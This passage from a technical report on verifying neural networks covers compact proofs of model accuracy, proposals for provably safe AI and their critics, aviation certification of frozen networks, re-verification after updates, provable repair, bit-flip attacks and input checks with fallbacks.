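Analysis of the weights suggested that the model gives each number an amount of attention that grows about 3.4-fold when the number increases by one, and that it copies the number with the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. For models with this structure, a proof can skip most sequences and check only simple ones with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the model is right on all the simple sequences related to a given sequence, it must be right on that sequence too.

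Cheaper proofs check even fewer cases. They treat parts of the model separately and assume the worst about anything that the explanation leaves out.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check the simple sequences | about 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, allowing for what they share | about 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without this allowance | about 2^21 | 34.9% |

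Using the explanation to check only simple sequences cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proven accuracy bound by less than five percentage points. Cutting the work by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by 25 more points. The last two rows differ because bounding two parts separately ignores the inputs they share, as interval arithmetic does in the example network. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving most of the shared effect into one of the two bounds.

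A poor explanation can weaken the guarantee here but can't make it false, because the researchers prove that their calculation gives a valid lower bound for any weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from other methods, and cites further work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

The guarantee is an average over all sequences, so a proved accuracy of 95.3 percent doesn't show which sequences the model might get wrong. Scaling the method to larger models is a harder problem. The part of a model that an explanation leaves out looks like noise, and though its real effect may be tiny, a proof has to assume that the errors in different parts add up in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude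 larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. Their models had only one layer, and a deeper model has more places for errors to build up.

### Extraction as a route to safe general AI

Some researchers see these small demonstrations as the beginning of a method for making very powerful AI safe. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should provably satisfy human-specified requirements, and that nothing else can guarantee control over it. They expect advances in automated theorem proving and mechanistic interpretability to let AI do much of this work.

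In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes that developers stop deploying their most powerful networks directly. A network would learn a task, and the developers would then extract its knowledge as ordinary software with a proof. He compares this to a researcher who invents an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. People would ask for the code and verify it rather than ask the researcher to steer the rocket.

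Tegmark calls the final step "vericoding". A person writes a formal specification, and an AI system writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Nobody has to read the program or the proof, because a small checker can confirm the proof. Tegmark says such a checker can be written in 300 lines of Python. When people wrote the code and AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. When AI also wrote the code, it succeeded on 27 percent of tasks in Lean, 44 percent in Rust and 82 percent in Dafny. These differences may reflect the tasks and proof tools in each language as well as the AI's ability.

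A failed attempt does little harm, since the checker rejects it and the AI can try again. But these rates measure how often AI can write verified code for a given specification, not how much of a network's knowledge anyone can extract. The evidence on extraction comes from work like MIPS, and Tegmark calls the addition program a toy example in another talk with the same title.

The specification also has to be complete. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the checker would accept the proof. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This requirement is easy to add for sorting, but nobody has a complete list of the requirements for "drive safely".

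#### Knowledge without a short program

Much of what networks learn may have no short program to extract. Most functions don't have one, because there are far more functions than short programs. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign yes or no to every string of 20 bits, and more than 99.9 percent of them need a program of over 130 kilobytes, about as long as the full table of answers. Trained networks aren't random functions, and some have learned functions as simple as addition. But the shortest program that recognises cats may be about as long as the network itself, and about as hard to understand.

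Tegmark accepts part of this, saying that people can express only a modest fraction of their knowledge as code. He conjectures that the fraction grows with intelligence, so a system close to superintelligence could export much more. No experiment described here tests this conjecture. His stronger reply is that the program can be too long for a person to read, as long as a computer can check the proof. VIPER's tree of 769 nodes supports this on a small scale. However, long programs tend to need long proofs, and the compact-proof experiments suggest that the parts of a network that nobody can explain also take a lot of computation to prove things about.

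#### Requirements without a formal statement

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that formal proof needs complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't provide. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which is very hard to obtain.

In the discussion of Dickson's post, a commenter who refers to "Max and my approach", apparently Omohundro, replies that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems that are possible to verify. This is a good answer to the argument that no algorithm can verify every program. Chip designers do something similar when they prove small components correct, but they still test the whole chip by simulation, and a chip is a much more controlled environment than a city or a living cell. Another commenter strongly favours software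 that comes with its own proofs but calls the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest a weaker requirement that avoids extracting a program. An AI system could be required to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, even if nobody understands the system itself. The control envelope for a car works much like this, but it relies on a simple formula for braking distance. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a new molecule is harmful or a piece of advice is misleading.

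Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical, partly because even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone isn't decisive, since verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and verifiers still settle thousands of useful cases. A missing definition of correct behaviour is a more serious obstacle, because a faster computer doesn't help with it.

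#### Whether verified tools can compete

The otherwise sceptical talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. It also argues that developers who build only verified tools instead of general AI would be at a competitive disadvantage. A company that extracts programs from a network can sell only the part of the network's behaviour that it manages to specify and prove correct, so it has less to sell than a company that deploys the network directly.

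Tegmark replies that controllable tools could deliver much of what people want from AI, including cures for diseases, if developers took the time to build them. He also proposes a law against AGI without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies may not sell a drug without such bounds. The law would remove the competitive disadvantage only where governments enforced it, and somebody would still have to define the bounds.

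## Approving a frozen network and re-verifying it when it changes

In aviation, an authority decides whether a network may be used, and a proof about the network does not by itself authorize its use. The authority also asks about many things that no verifier examines, including how the developer's changes to the network will affect the evidence.

### What an aviation authority asks for

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for applicants seeking approval of an AI system. They include what the system should and should not be used for, how the developers selected and labeled the data, whether the role they give to people is realistic when something goes wrong, and how the operator will notice if performance declines after deployment. A verifier helps answer only one of EASA's questions, whether the model does its intended job robustly.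 An applicant who had proved property A, that the example network's output y never exceeds 2.5 on the square, would still have to explain why 2.5 is the right limit and who acts if the program fails.

The usual evidence for aviation software doesn't suit neural networks. Engineers normally trace each piece of code to a written requirement, but the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* points out that nobody can trace thousands of weights this way. Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that a single test of a neural network can reach 100 percent coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Proofs could help, since they cover a set of inputs and don't depend on code coverage.

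The authority then has to decide whether to trust the verifier. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may not need its own formal approval if its output is fully and independently verified. Applying the same principle to verifiers would favour those that produce proof certificates, because a small checker could do the independent verification.

### Texts written for frozen networks

As of September 2026, the European and US texts on machine learning in aircraft described here were non-binding guidance, proposals or plans. They all deal mainly with networks that have finished training.

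EASA published the second issue of its concept paper in March 2024, describing it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning (training on inputs paired with the desired outputs). EASA also excludes the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels, A and B. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

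They explain that operational experience is limited and that nobody has agreed on assurance methods for the most critical uses. Supervised learning is also better understood than the alternatives. EASA wants applicants to separate training from use and to focus on the static model that will run on the aircraft. It is exploring formal methods, runtime monitors and automatically generated tests as acceptable evidence, so an applicant may offer a proof but doesn't have to. In the concept paper, EASA also asks for a measurable bound on how well the model generalises to new data. A proof of something like property A can't supply that bound, because the bound is a statistical claim.

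EASA has since widened the range of learning techniques it covers. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, in systems that assist people or work with them. According to Bailey's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), a second proposal, due in 2026, will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by August 12 (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and operations with no human present. Including reinforcement learning doesn't by itself admit systems that keep learning in operation, because a developer can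 finish the training before deployment and freeze the result.

The FAA's AI roadmap (2024), first officially released in August of that year, draws the clearest distinction between "learned" AI, which developers train offline and which stays static in operation, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Learned AI can go through safety assurance once, before use. Nobody can qualify every version of a learning AI, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself.

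The FAA expects existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, which is fixed after training, although engineers will need new methods of showing compliance. These may include criteria for choosing suitable formal methods, which the FAA mentions only briefly. It treats learning AI, which keeps changing during operation, as a research topic that may need new regulations, such as recurrent certification, but doesn't forbid it.

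A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that is meant to align the two authorities. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and slides from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the target for publication. In the draft process, engineers train and verify a model before building it into the aircraft's software or hardware, so the process assumes a finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first release covers only levels C and D because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. They describe verification as confirming that the data and the trained model meet their requirements, which allows a proof but doesn't require one. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists an analysis of what the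 standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

The FAA's main concern about the draft is that it emphasises the development process over evaluation of the network that will fly. This ought to make the FAA receptive to proofs, because they are about the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to address six characteristics. One is sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and a verifier can bound this change. Others, such as the expected error on new inputs, are statistical and need data.

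Collins Aerospace has gone through the American process with a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose this network as a low-risk trial, at level D, because the network only gives advice. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and procedure, and test results. The FAA then agreed on a method for showing that such evidence meets the regulations. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof in this evidence, so the FAA may not need one for a low-risk function.

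### What EASA and Collins tried in 2023

EASA and Collins had already studied what formal methods could contribute, in a project called ForMuLA that ended with a report in April 2023. Their test case was a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. People on the ground use its estimates to plan maintenance.

EASA reports that the partners used formal methods and supporting statistical techniques to assess data quality, model stability and robustness, and whether the model behaved as intended. They concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several key objectives in the concept paper. The report recommends no particular tool and names scalability as the main obstacle, especially for networks with many inputs.

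Verifiers have improved since then, and in 2026 they proved or disproved every property in the Collins benchmark of similar networks. Even with a faster verifier, engineers working on a camera system that detects runways would still have no formula defining what a runway looks like in an image.

The results of ForMuLA contributed to a larger EASA research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, run by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. EASA now cites that project for practical methods of testing generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

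### Changes that void a result

Approval applies to one version of a network, and few products stay at their first version. Even small changes can make property A false:

| Change | Example | Largest y on the square |
|---|---|---|
| None | All weights are 1 or −1 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | The first output weight rises from 1 to 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Pruning (removing connections) | x2 no longer reaches the first hidden neuron | 3 |
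| Quantisation (coarser weights) | Every weight becomes a multiple of 0.6, so 1 becomes 1.2 | 2.88 |
| New software library | The program adds numbers in a different order | 2, to within a millionth |
| Corrupted memory | One bit of an 8-bit weight flips | up to about 3.01 |

Pruning the connection from x2 to the first hidden neuron makes the output larger at (1, −1). That neuron used to receive 1 − 1 = 0 and now receives 1, while the second neuron still contributes 2.

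The new library is harmless here, but it could break a property that holds by a slim margin. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects an impact analysis after any change to the platform the network runs on, and that the earlier certification doesn't carry over automatically. The FAA requires safety assurance for each new version of a learned system, and acknowledges that this limits how often developers can release updates. It asks for methods whose effort is proportional to the size of the revision, and researchers have developed several that avoid re-verifying the network from scratch.

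### Proving a margin for the weights

One approach is to prove the property in advance for a whole range of weights. Suppose that both output weights of the example network may move by up to r from their value of 1. The outputs of the hidden neurons are never negative, so y is largest when both weights are 1 + r:

y ≤ (1 + r) × [ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)] ≤ 2(1 + r).

The network reaches this maximum at (1, 1), so property A holds as long as 2(1 + r) is at most 2.5, which means r is at most 0.25. If fine-tuning moves the output weights to 1.2 and 0.9, a developer only has to check that neither weight has changed by more than 0.25. A weight of 1.3 fails this check, so the developer has to verify the property again. The property can still hold when a weight fails the check. For example, a weight of 0.5 also fails, but it can only make y smaller.

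*ModelStar* (2026) is a method for proving properties over such ranges of weights. In general, the verifier treats a weight as another quantity with a lower and an upper limit. If only one layer varies, its inputs are known for a given network input, and its result is linear in the uncertain weights. If several layers vary, the bounds loosen, and the example network's margin drops to about 0.079 when all six weights can vary.

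Small changes also add up across a wide layer. If each of a neuron's 784 weights may change by up to 0.001 and its inputs lie between 0 and 1, the neuron's total can shift by up to 0.784. Fine-tuning rarely moves every weight in the worst direction, but the proof must cover that case. These margins are therefore more useful for rounding, where the developer knows the largest change beforehand, than for retraining with no limit on how far the weights move.

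### Reusing the cases of an earlier proof

When an update falls outside the proven range, the old proof can still save work. A verifier uses much of its computation to decide which neurons to split on, and after a small update the same splits will often work again.

The proof of property A by branch and bound ended with three closed cases. Suppose the first output weight has changed to 1.2. The verifier can go straight to the same cases and recompute their bounds:

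| Case | New output | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | ReLU(b) | 2 |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | 1.2a + b = 2.2·x1 + 0.2·x2 | 2.4 |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | 1.2a = 1.2·x1 + 1.2·x2 | 2.4 |

All three bounds are below 2.5, so the property holds for the new network. With a weight of 1.3, the last two bounds would be 2.6, so the verifier could go straight to those two cases to search for a counterexample, and it would find one at (1, 1).

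The first proof computed bounds for five sets of inputs, two of which it then split further, so the second proof needs bounds for only the other three. In general, a tree with N closed cases has N − 1 nodes that were split, so skipping those nodes saves at most about half the work. Further savings have to come from improving the tree. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) also discards splits that did little to tighten the bounds the first time. It reports average speed-ups of 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu networks, compared with verifying the updated network from scratch.

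Reusing the splits is safe even if the update was large. The cases still cover the whole square, whatever the weights are, and the verifier recomputes every bound. A poor choice of old cases slows verification but can't produce a false proof. Reusing the old *bounds* would be unsound, because they depend on the weights.

### Repairing a network with a proof

When the verifier finds a fault, the developer can add the counterexample to the training data, retrain the network and verify it again. Each retraining can introduce new faults, so this may take many rounds and is not guaranteed to end.

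Provable repair instead calculates a change to the weights that removes the fault. Suppose the example network must keep y at or below 1.5 whenever x2 is zero or positive, and that it should still output 2 at (1, −1), which is outside that region. Let v and w be the two output weights. Changing them doesn't affect where the hidden neurons switch, so the network remains linear on the same triangles as before. It is enough to check their corners:

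- at (1, 0), y = v + w, which must be at most 1.5;
- at (1, 1), y = 2v, which must be at most 1.5;
- at (1, −1), y = 2w, which must equal 2.

At the remaining corners in the region, y is 0 whatever the weights are. The last condition gives w = 1, so v can be at most 0.5. The smallest repair is therefore to lower v from 1 to 0.5. A linear program can solve the same kind of problem for a larger network. Because the corners account for every input in the region, the solution also proves that the fault is gone.

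Weights in earlier layers are harder to repair, because changing them moves the boundaries between the linear pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this by splitting the network into two channels. One keeps the old weights and determines which neurons are active, while the other uses the new weights to compute the values. The boundaries then stay where they were, so a linear program can again find the smallest change to a single layer that meets the requirement, if one exists. However, the result is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, so the software that runs it has to change too. The repaired network's output can also jump at a boundary where the original was continuous.

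A repair can damage behaviour that the requirement doesn't mention. In the example, the output at (1, 1) falls from 2 to 1, although 1.5 would have been acceptable. The developer can add conditions to protect particular outputs, but if there are too many, there may be no repair that satisfies them all. The repaired network is a new version, so an authority would also want the rest of the evidence for it.

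### Flipped bits

Weights can also change without an update. Radiation or an attacker can flip bits in the memory that stores them. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that electrical leakage changes bits in a neighbouring row.

The damage from a flipped bit depends on how the program stores the weight. In single-precision floating point, flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. An 8-bit integer stays between −128 and 127, which limits the damage. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks on unquantised networks that succeeded almost 99 percent of the time. But it also cites work in which flipping one critical bit, on average, was enough to attack a quantised network.

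Suppose the example network stores its six weights in 8 bits each, with 127 standing for 1 and −127 for −1. There are then 48 possible single-bit flips. Four of them break property A, all in weights that connect x2 to a hidden neuron. For instance, flipping the sign bit of the −127 in the second neuron changes the stored value to 1, so x2 has almost no effect on that neuron and the output at (1, 1) rises from 2 to about 3.01. The other 44 flips leave the maximum output below 2.3.

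Checking each flip separately is easy with 48 flips, but a network with a million 8-bit weights has eight million. Zhang and colleagues' tool, BFAVerifier, therefore replaces the attacked weight with a range that contains all its possible values and runs one bound calculation for the whole range. The resulting bounds can be too loose, because the flipped values are often far apart. Flipping one bit of the weight stored as −127 gives −128, −125, −123, −119, −111, −95, −63 or 1, and a range that covers them all includes many values that no single flip can produce. Dividing the range into smaller ones tightens the bounds. If they still don't prove the property, BFAVerifier encodes the question exactly as a mixed-integer linear program.

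The researchers tested it on handwritten digits and ACAS Xu, with networks of 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, weights of 4 to 8 bits, and up to four flipped bits. The range method was up to 30 times faster than checking every flip with a standard bound method, and it proved a similar number of properties. The exact encoding settled many properties that the bounds couldn't. For most of the tested networks, the researchers could verify that no permitted flip would break the property on the given set of inputs.

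By default, these guarantees assume that the attacker can change only one parameter. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that current attacks have little control over where a flip lands, and they exclude attackers who can write to memory directly. A developer can guard against those attackers by having the program regularly hash its weights and compare the result with the approved value. This takes little time for networks as small as those of ACAS Xu. It detects every kind of change to the weights, but only at the next check, so a bit-flip proof is useful for covering bit flips between checks.

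### When the inputs leave the verified set

Freezing a network makes the proof possible but prevents the network from adapting when the world changes. Sensors age, airlines fly new routes, and other aircraft behave in ways that the training data didn't include. The network processes an input from outside the verified set like any other, and its output doesn't show that the proof no longer applies. For instance, the example network returns 4 at (2, 0), which is outside its verified set.

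The program around the network therefore has to check each input before using the result. For the example network, it checks that x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. An ACAS Xu network needs ten comparisons, two for each of its five inputs. If the check fails, the program ignores the network and uses a fallback.

The simplest fallback is to move the input to the nearest permitted value. The program would treat (2, 0) as (1, 0) and return 2, so property A would hold for every input. But the program would be acting on a false reading, so its output could be within the limits and still be wrong.

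A separate fallback controller can do better. In the water tank, an inflow of 0.8 per minute instead of 0.2 eventually pushed the level above its limit of 1.5. The verified inputs only go up to 1, so an input check would detect the problem earlier, when the level reaches 1.3. Suppose the fallback opens a larger drain that lowers the level by 1 per minute. With the inflow, the level then falls by 0.2 per minute until the network can take over again. Under the network's control, a level of 1 or less never rises above 1.3 in one step, so the combined system stays below 1.5 at this inflow. The network doesn't adapt to the new conditions, but the proof now also depends on the fallback, so somebody has to verify that the larger drain works.

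The check does not catch every problem. If a faulty sensor reports 0.5 when the level is 1.5, the input passes the check and the program continues to use the network. An input can also lie in the verified set but be unlike anything in the training data. Property A still holds for that input, but the network's answer may be poor, so the operator has to monitor accuracy separately.

Checking whether each input lies inside a verified set is often useless for images. A robustness proof covers only tiny changes to particular pictures, and a new picture from a camera will almost never be that close to one of them, so the check would reject nearly every picture. Developers can instead test statistically whether a picture resembles the training data, but a picture that passes may still be outside the verified set.

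The fallback on an aircraft is often the pilot. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", because people need training, alerts and enough time to take over. When nobody is present, the fallback has to be another automatic system.

Inputs that fail the check are also useful data for the next version. The FAA allows developers of a learned system to record data in service, train on it offline and release an update, as long as the update goes through safety assurance. The system can still learn from experience, but only as fast as its developers can verify each new version and get it approved.
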